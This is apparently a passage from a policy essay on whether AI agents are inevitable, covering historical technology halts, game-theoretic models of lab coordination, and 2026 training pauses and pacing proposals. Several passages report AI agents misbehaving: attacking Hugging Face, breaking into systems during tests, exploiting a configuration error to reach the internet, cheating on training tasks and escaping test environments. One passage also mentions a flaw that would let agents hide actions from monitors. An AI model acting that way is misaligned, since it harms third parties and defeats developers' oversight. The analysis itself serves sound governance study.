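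The release of DeepSeek-R1 also weakens one part of the case against unilateral restraint, the claim that a laboratory can influence its rivals by staying in front. A leading laboratory shows its rivals what to build next, which may speed them up more than its example of careful development slows them down.

### Scarce chips

A company that copies a published method still needs the chips to run it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, which thinks copying narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep working during that time. The leaders can also read the same papers, which limits how much open publication helps followers catch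 up.

Followers have nevertheless improved their models without much larger training runs. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about 4 points higher in December 2025 than the updated R1 had in May, although the two took nearly the same estimated computing power to train. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much, on a speculative estimate. Each score is very uncertain, but it is fairly clear that the best open models have stayed within a year of the leading ones, even though their developers have far fewer chips.

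The need for chips is therefore a reason to expect delay, but not prevention. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. After that, much depends on politics, smuggling and rented computing power.

### What a few months are worth

A short delay can be valuable if people use it. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on AISI's standalone hacking tasks. In longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

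The end of that window has consequences for security. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A few extra months would have given Mozilla, which makes Firefox, time to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The remaining gap can also be wider than general benchmarks suggest. In Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

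This evidence supports limited release better than it supports abstention. If all the leaders abstained, society would have more time for safety research and legislation, but defenders would have no early copy of the dangerous system to help them prepare. Whether limited release or abstention provides the more useful delay depends on the danger. An early copy helps a great deal with finding software flaws, but its value is much less obvious if the danger is that the laboratory will lose control of it.

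American officials already act as though months matter in AI development. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. A lead over a rival is a different benefit from a delay for everyone, but it is hard to value the lead so highly and dismiss the delay as worthless.

### "Someone else will do it"

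The futility argument can also serve as a moral excuse. If the payroll programmer knew that a colleague would otherwise steal the wages, her theft might leave the workers no worse off, but she would still be responsible for it. Likewise, a developer whose agents break into another company can't escape blame by pointing out that a rival would have sold similar agents.

The comparison has limits. Building agents isn't wrong in the way stealing is, and a developer might sincerely expect its version to be safer than the one that would replace it, in which case building agents could reduce the total harm. But the developer then has to show that its version is safer and that its participation doesn't speed up the others, and neither follows from the claim that someone else would build agents anyway.

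No later release could refute this moral point, but accepting it doesn't make agents any easier to avoid. A developer could abstain in good conscience and still delay agents by only a month.

### Holding back if others do

A developer can offer to hold back only as long as its rivals do, rather than abstaining alone or carrying on regardless.

In the delay model, suppose three leaders would reach an ability in months 0, 1 and 2, and the fastest follower in month 9. If only the first leader abstains, the ability arrives one month late; if the first two abstain, two months late; and if all three abstain, nine months late, or later if the follower had been learning from them. Each leader can therefore truthfully say that abstaining alone would achieve almost nothing, even though abstaining together could achieve a lot.

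Laboratories already accept this reasoning when it lets them do more. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that can monitor its rivals closely enough to loosen its rules in response could also tighten its rules when they tighten theirs, though it would need more reliable information about what they were training in private.

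Followers also choose whether to publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, citing DeepSeek, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases and Meta has changed its mind more than once. A follower that publishes its weights spreads an ability to everyone rather than to just one more company, and any later agreement then has to deal with many more people. DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 therefore made the futility argument truer for every other developer.

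## Dominant technologies that were halted or redirected

An offer to hold back if others do is only worth making if people have held back together before. Barnett and colleagues find the history discouraging, and base their claim that agents are inevitable largely on past inventions. They argue that people can slow or regulate a technology that offers a large, quick advantage, but can't forgo it.

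### Inventions that arrive together

Inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. In a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later.

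This suggests that one inventor can't prevent much by abstaining, since Gray would have introduced the telephone if Bell hadn't. That supports the spread premise, which R1 had already made very plausible. It has less bearing on whether a society can reject an invention, because nobody was trying to stop aluminium. Inventions also don't always appear as soon as they are possible. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of the flying shuttle, a simple aid to weaving that appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years.

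Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, currency and a tax bureaucracy. They conclude from such cases that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and they list the wheel among the inventions that separate societies made independently.

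Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that they could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people in work, so he has a commercial interest too.)

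The unused wheels show that people don't adopt every useful invention they know about. But wheels help porters much less than ox drivers, so Mesoamericans may not have given up much. The Spanish conquest also makes the example awkward for Drago. The Aztec capital fell two years after Cortés arrived, largely because of smallpox and his local allies, but also because the Spanish had steel, horses and guns. A society can do without a powerful technology for centuries as long as its rivals lack it too, but AI companies aren't isolated from their rivals in that way.

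### Three failed bans

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of governments failing to control a technology. Catholic monarchies of the 15th and 16th centuries licensed and censored printers but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the government. Both efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

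The main users of these technologies never agreed to give them up. The monarchs wanted presses that printed approved books, Britain wanted to keep the machines for itself, and American officials wanted to go on reading other people's messages. Encryption is the closest match for a downloadable reasoning model, because anyone who had a copy could make another for almost nothing. The bans are good evidence that secrecy and export rules don't fully contain a technology, but they barely test the coordination premise, which is about joint restraint.

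### The rule about substitutes

Two counterexamples are nuclear power, which the United States almost stopped building, and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily restrain a technology if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, and homes without nuclear power can run on coal or gas. People can also restrain a technology whose benefits come slowly, and cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge. When the advantage is quick and overwhelming, as with nuclear weapons, they argue that attempts at prevention fail.

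Drago objects that this retreats from the earlier claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because anything people decline to build can be declared unimportant afterwards. This is a fair criticism of the essay, which never says how large or how quick an advantage must be. The rule could still be tested, though nobody seems to have done so. Someone would have to score technologies on their advantage and available substitutes before knowing what happened to them, then look for one that scored high and was stopped anyway.

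Drago's discussion of renewable energy does more damage. Wind and solar power were once far too expensive to compete with coal, and governments subsidised them anyway. The cost of such technologies tends to fall with experience:

C(x) = C₁x^(−b),

where x is the total amount produced so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets the speed of learning. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings bring it down to about 11% of the original. So a society can create a substitute by paying for it before it is worth buying, and the rule about substitutes then restricts people much less than it seems to.

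Drago says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but in 2024 they produced about a third, and nearly half of that came from hydroelectric dams. The shift to renewables took decades. A government that wanted non-agentic AI to compete with agents would have to subsidise it while agents were getting cheaper too.

### Chemicals in fridges and lead in petrol

Few abandoned technologies had been as dominant as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments required them to phase CFCs out. Every member of the United Nations joined.

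In 1987, industry had substitutes for CFCs in spray cans but not in many other uses. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had wound down its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and restarted it in the mid-1980s, once regulation looked likely again. The threat of regulation therefore helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable. The Montreal Protocol also limited trade with countries that stayed out and funded the switch in poorer member countries. When someone resumed making a banned CFC in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected the extra gas, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell.

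Nearly all petrol contained lead in 1970 because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. The United States began to phase it out that decade, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Countries did not need a treaty, because each one that banned lead got cleaner air at home whatever its neighbours did. The phase-out is therefore a poor model for handling dangers that cross borders, but a better one for changing a product without giving it up, since drivers kept their cars.

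### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) uses nuclear power to study why people sometimes forgo valuable technologies. It found that only two American reactors begun since 1978 had been built, both at Vogtle in Georgia. Local protests in the 1960s grew into national organisations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts isn't sure whether activists intended this or whether the regulator had no reason to care about cost.

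The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* puts less weight on public fear and more on bad economics and poor regulation. The two accounts overlap, since regulation was part of the economics. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that the costs weren't inherent in the technology, since France built a standard series of reactors in 65 to 90 months each, with only modest cost increases. But even with a supportive government, France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, took 17 years and cost between €13.2 billion and €23.7 billion. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) attributes this to an overcomplicated design, organisational failures and lost expertise.

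How much did the United States give up? AI Impacts supposes that a fifth of its electricity moved from coal to nuclear power at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour:

0.2 × 4 billion MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year.

If the nuclear plants replaced gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, which fits the rule about substitutes. Most of the loss came from air pollution, which AI Impacts estimates caused thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths a year. No power company could have earned much by preventing those deaths. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* lists this uncertainty about who would have profited as the biggest reason to doubt its cases.

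Germany went further by closing nuclear plants that already worked. Angela Merkel's government decided to close them in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and the last reactors shut in April 2023. According to one estimate that AI Impacts cites, closing half the plants led each year to $1.6 billion in added operating expenses, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths, against a benefit of $0.2 billion from less waste and accident risk. Germany accepted substitutes that were clearly worse on these figures.

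The American halt may turn out to be a long delay. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that technology companies' interest in nuclear power has surged as they look for electricity to run AI, but notes that costs and delays have ended hopes for nuclear power before. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weaker rules could lead society to tolerate more exposure to radiation.

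Supersonic airliners are a weaker case, since they never dominated air travel. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers until 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them. It burned so much fuel that it might have remained a luxury even without the ban. Donald Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban in 2025.

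### Technologies stopped early

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with laboratory safety rules in February 1975. The pause worked among a small group of researchers who mostly knew one another and did not yet have products to sell.

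Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. Barnett and colleagues are right that this is weak evidence about technologies with quick rewards.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and a treaty banned them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspectors to check compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. The states that did comply may have lost little, since germs are hard to aim and several of those states had nuclear weapons.

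Nuclear weapons are only a partial example of a halted technology, because nine countries have them. But Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered in his Verfassungsblog survey, and most of these governments gave up. Subtracting the nine nuclear-armed countries leaves roughly 22 to 29 programmes that produced no lasting arsenal. Some of the countries that stopped could rely on an ally's weapons, which again looks like a substitute.

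AI Impacts has investigated two further cases in which professional norms were the main reason a technology was held back. Cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments. During the covid pandemic, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier, but no company tried it until several had been approved through conventional trials. Ethics boards are blamed if a trial goes wrong and get little credit for lives saved, so they tend to refuse approval.

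| Technology | How dominant | Size and speed of advantage | Close substitute | Main actors | Could others detect breaches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Standard worldwide | Moderate, immediate | For some uses at first, later for most | A few chemical companies, all governments | Yes, in the air | Near end |
| Leaded petrol | Nearly all petrol | Small, immediate | Yes | Oil refiners, each government | Yes, by testing fuel | Change of form, over 50 years |
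| Nuclear power, US | A fifth of electricity | Moderate, slow | Coal, then gas | Power companies, one regulator | Yes | New building nearly halted, perhaps a delay |
| Nuclear power, Germany | About a fifth of electricity in 2010 | Moderate, immediate | Yes, but dirtier | A few companies, one government | Yes | End, in one country |
| Supersonic airliners | Never | Small, immediate | Ordinary jets | A few manufacturers and governments | Yes | Delay |
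| Human cloning | Never | Unclear, decades away | Other fertility treatment | Many laboratories | Poorly | No known use so far |
| Biological weapons | In a few arsenals | Doubtful | Other weapons | A few states | Poorly | Ban, with secret breaches |
| Recombinant DNA | New | Large, years away | No | A small group of laboratories | Partly, from publications | Short delay, then change of form |
| Nuclear weapons | Central to the great powers | Very large, immediate | An ally's weapons, for some | Nine armed states | Tests yes, early work less so | Limited spread |

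### Where agent training fits

Training the most capable agents resembles the successes in that only a few companies can do it, and they need huge data centres that are hard to hide. However, AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas nobody could mistake a reactor for something else. An inspector would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. The step from a pretrained model to a reasoning model is especially easy to miss, because it can take so little computing power.

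The commercial rewards of AI agents look more like those of technologies that people failed to restrain. Maas lists features that have helped people hold back on their own, such as long development without profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He thought in 2022 that these were weak or absent in AI, and agents have since earned billions of dollars while still failing much of the time. Their military uses and the ease of copying a model's weights also make restraint harder.

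Accidents could change public attitudes toward AI. AI Impacts finds that opponents of nuclear power still cite memorable disasters decades later, and that one accident that killed very few people directly decided German policy. The Hugging Face attack is the nearest equivalent for agents. But AI researchers have built careers and companies on the technology, so a taboo would be harder to establish than it was in climate science. Restrictions on AI may also need wider compliance than restrictions on nuclear power. Each nuclear plant adds a similar amount of waste, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, so even a few holdouts could make the restrictions fail.

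The petrol case suggests the more modest aim of removing a harmful component while keeping the product. Drivers wanted to travel and had no particular wish to burn lead, just as the programmer with the broken payroll software wants it fixed and doesn't care how the developer trained the agent. If the product doesn't depend on lasting goals or a willingness to cheat, developers might remove them as refiners removed lead. But if the danger comes from autonomy itself, developers can't remove it so easily, because autonomy is part of what customers are buying.

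Barnett and colleagues could accept nearly every result in the table, since they allow for delay. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees with them that technology largely shapes society but holds that choices still matter. Canada and India were both bound to leave the British Empire, he argues, yet Canada left gradually and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands died in India. A society that develops AI agents ten years later, with better laws, may likewise turn out quite differently.

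### What a chosen sample can show

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses brainstorming, asking people and reading to look for technologies that somebody resisted. That is a sensible way to learn how resistance works, but it can't show how often resistance succeeds. Twenty successes would be a 50% success rate out of forty serious attempts, but 2% out of a thousand. Barnett and colleagues picked bans that failed, so their cases can't show the success rate either. Most of the cases listed in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, including CFCs, are also uninvestigated.

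Maas thinks the record makes people too pessimistic about halting technologies, because dangerous weapons that were built are remembered better than those that were only planned. He may be right, but it is also easy to credit restraint when a technology had practical limits. He says electric cars, which had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, lost out because people preferred more "masculine" petrol engines, but their batteries also gave them a short range. Maas has since compiled a longer list that rates each case by the strength of the restraint and its relevance to AI, though he describes the ratings as subjective.

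The nuclear weapons programmes come closest to a fair sample because Maas counts the failures of restraint along with the successes. In the other cases, a handful of successes is enough to refute the claim that people can never stop a profitable technology, but not to show why restraint worked. CFCs had few producers, breaches of the ban could be detected, and substitutes were on the way, so nobody can tell from that case which of these conditions an AI agreement could do without.

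### Believing in inevitability

People argue about AI from historical cases partly because technical knowledge is limited. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that forecasts of a world transformed by AGI depend on assumptions about history that no experiment can settle, such as whether past growth will continue. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have also misjudged trends. The forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

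This criticism applies directly to Barnett and colleagues, who use the histories of the telephone and the Aztecs to predict the future of AI. It applies less to the case built on reasoning models, because experiments can show whether the training works and sales figures can show whether customers want agents. Only the coordination premise still depends on an interpretation of history.

Fisher and Severini also warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. Suppose each of two laboratories values joint restraint at 3, holding back alone at 0, and building at 2 whatever the other does. If a laboratory thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint has an expected value of 3q, so the laboratory should hold back only if q is above two-thirds. Persuading both laboratories that the race is unstoppable would therefore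 lead both to build, even though each would prefer joint restraint.

The result changes if building while the rival holds back is worth 4. Building is then the better choice for every value of q, so the laboratories would race even if each was sure the other would stop. Changing their beliefs would not prevent this unless the rewards also changed.

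## Pauses, rules and agreements that could have changed course

Whether two laboratories race to build agents can depend solely on how much each gains by building them while the other holds back. The race is strictly inevitable only if that gain is large and nobody can reduce it.

### Two versions of the race

The table collects one laboratory's payoffs from the earlier example of two laboratories deciding whether to race. Its rival faces the same choice.

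| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build, if a lead is very valuable | 4 | 2 |
| Build, if a lead adds nothing | 2 | 2 |

If a lead is very valuable, the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both build even though they would prefer that neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies. If a lead adds nothing, they are in an assurance game, where each holds back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

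That confidence is harder to get with more rivals. If each of four rivals independently holds back with a probability of 0.9, all four hold back only about 66% of the time. That is just short of two-thirds, so the laboratory should build if a single builder is enough to spoil the agreement.

A government can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by punishing whoever builds. If it catches a builder with probability d and imposes a penalty F, building is worth 4 − dF against a restrained rival and 2 − dF against a builder. A laboratory that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too once dF is above 1, and once dF is above 2 it should hold back whatever its rival does.

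Laboratories can also punish each other. Suppose they choose every month, and both go back to building for good once either discovers a breach. A laboratory that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices, k months later, and 2 a month from then on. If it values each month at a fraction δ of the month before, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

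With δ = 0.9, the agreement holds if breaches are detected within six months but fails if detection takes a year. It also fails if a few months of secret work would win the race, because the threat of future punishment would then deter no one.

### What stopped in 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The companies had to decide how much to give up. OpenAI explained its response in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic explained its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers OpenAI's later pause, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* covers Anthropic's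 delay in November.

| What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI wanted safer training environments and more evidence of good behaviour | The run restarted, while some small experiments stayed on hold |
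| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training resumed without internet access |
| Launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI kept selling other agents |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in summer | The break-ins during tests | Most had resumed by 31 August |
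| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security and alignment work, not an incident | Anthropic may extend the delay |

Nobody gave up training agents. The companies used the time to make agent training safer, with better-isolated computers and software that monitors the models. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves.

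The pauses show that companies can stop voluntarily despite competition, but they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year. An 11-day pause does little harm to a company's competitive position when the leading laboratories are months apart, and OpenAI had selfish reasons to fix its security. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. Axios doubted that companies could do this under market pressure.

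Anthropic's six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker isn't a strong source, but if this is right, Google didn't stop when Anthropic held back, which is what the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

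Anthropic also changed how it trains its agents. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In a later experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is the company's own research, but it suggests that developers can make agents considerably less dangerous while still using outcome-based reinforcement learning. Strict inevitability is therefore much less plausible for reckless agents than for agents in general.

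### Promises to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories argued that no company or country can slow down alone. They didn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

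Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it rolled this back in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy sets public goals but calls them "no hard commitments". Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a milder promise, in which laboratories commit to a speed limit unless it would put them behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". This exception makes sense for a single company, but if every company thinks its rivals are less cautious, none of them will slow down.

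Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported the essay. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold the results from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

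Evaluators can shorten the time a breach stays hidden, though they don't change what a laboratory gains by building. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. However, thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

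The game also assumes that laboratories would prefer joint restraint, but Amodei may not want a joint halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that it can be safe. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, he wouldn't accept one even with better verification, though he might then accept a slower pace.

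### Limits on training

Governments could try to change the payoffs by limiting computing power, but this works badly against the step from a pretrained model to a reasoning model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out, in the month R1 was released, that most planned rules assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs.

R1 shows the problem. DeepSeek's base model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token. Its pretraining therefore took about

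6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added less than 4%. The European Union's main threshold for stricter duties is 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many. A lower threshold would catch R1, but it would also catch many models that nobody had trained to act.

A limit on long-horizon training would be better targeted. A regulator could, for example, forbid developers to reward a model for tasks that take it more than an hour without a person's approval. But a developer could split a long task into short ones and have each agent leave notes for the next, as the Hugging Face attackers did. It could also fine-tune a model on traces from someone else's long-horizon agent, which involves no reward. Inspectors would therefore have to check the training data and tasks as well as the chips. Evaluators inside the company could do this much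 more easily than customs officers or analysts using satellite images.

Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. In his November essay, he proposes letting regulators block training, internal use or release if a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This would amount to a form of licensing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also defines pacing by capability in *How to pace the US frontier*.

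Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. If a company produced a new model every four months and could make no progress on the next one while it waited, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months, and a 14-day wait would lengthen it to about four and a half. The real slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

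### Liability and public money

Liability works like the penalty in the game because it lowers the value of building by the expected cost of damage. It doesn't require companies to reach an agreement or a regulator to predict which model will be dangerous. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules, and thezvi agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

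Public funding instead makes restraint more rewarding. If non-agentic systems were good enough to raise the value of holding back alone from 0 to above 2, a laboratory would no longer need to build agents just because its rival did. A government that spent $1 billion on Scientist AI would give it 25 times LawZero's $40 million. That would be only about 1.4% of what Anthropic has committed to pay for computing in the year to September 2027, so it would fund a serious test of the idea but not a competitor.

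### What the law says about autonomy

Current law does little about autonomy itself. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", but this only helps determine which software the law covers. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, the Act will require systems that people can oversee and stop. Regulators can also consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding whether stricter duties should apply. These rules don't prevent a company from training an agent to work alone for a week.

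California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers must plan for these risks, but the law doesn't limit how autonomous their models can be. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

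In the clearest US–China statement on AI autonomy, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The statement covered no other decisions and set up no inspections. In 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, which any agreement on training would need.

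Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of some AI law, but Donald Trump could veto it.

### Cheats, regulators and China

One objection to an agreement is that a company could secretly train agents in a data centre that looks like any other. This is convincing for small runs and impossible to answer for R1-sized experiments, but less convincing for the most capable agents, because the largest reinforcement learning runs now need far more computing power and involve many employees who might report a breach. An agreement could still work despite some small-scale cheating if the large runs were detected within a few months.

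Critics also doubt that anyone will enforce the rules well. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, who argues that Amodei's plan depends on the officials who would control it, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) has the opposite worry, that companies might be left to regulate themselves. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Both worries are reasonable and justify designing the regulator carefully, but they aren't evidence that regulation would have no effect.

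The American government has already stopped frontier models from reaching customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions applied to release, not training, but they show that a government can quickly impose a burden on the leading companies. AI Futures Project claims that Washington could require American companies to limit the pace of AI development now, with almost no preparation.

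Competition from China is the hardest objection to delaying American models. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each new American model came 90 days late and Chinese progress continued at the same speed, that lead would be gone after two to four models. But Chinese companies learn from American ones, so they would probably slow down too. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips, which might lengthen the lead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates, at least in the ability to advance the frontier, and that the risk is manageable.

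A joint agreement would avoid this problem, but neither government seemed eager for one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold China back, which was predictable because his essay also asked for chip controls. This response is good evidence that China would reject an American plan to stay ahead, but much weaker evidence that it would reject equal limits on both countries.

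### When reversal was cheapest

Any answer to this is a counterfactual judgement, since nobody can rerun 2023 with different decisions.

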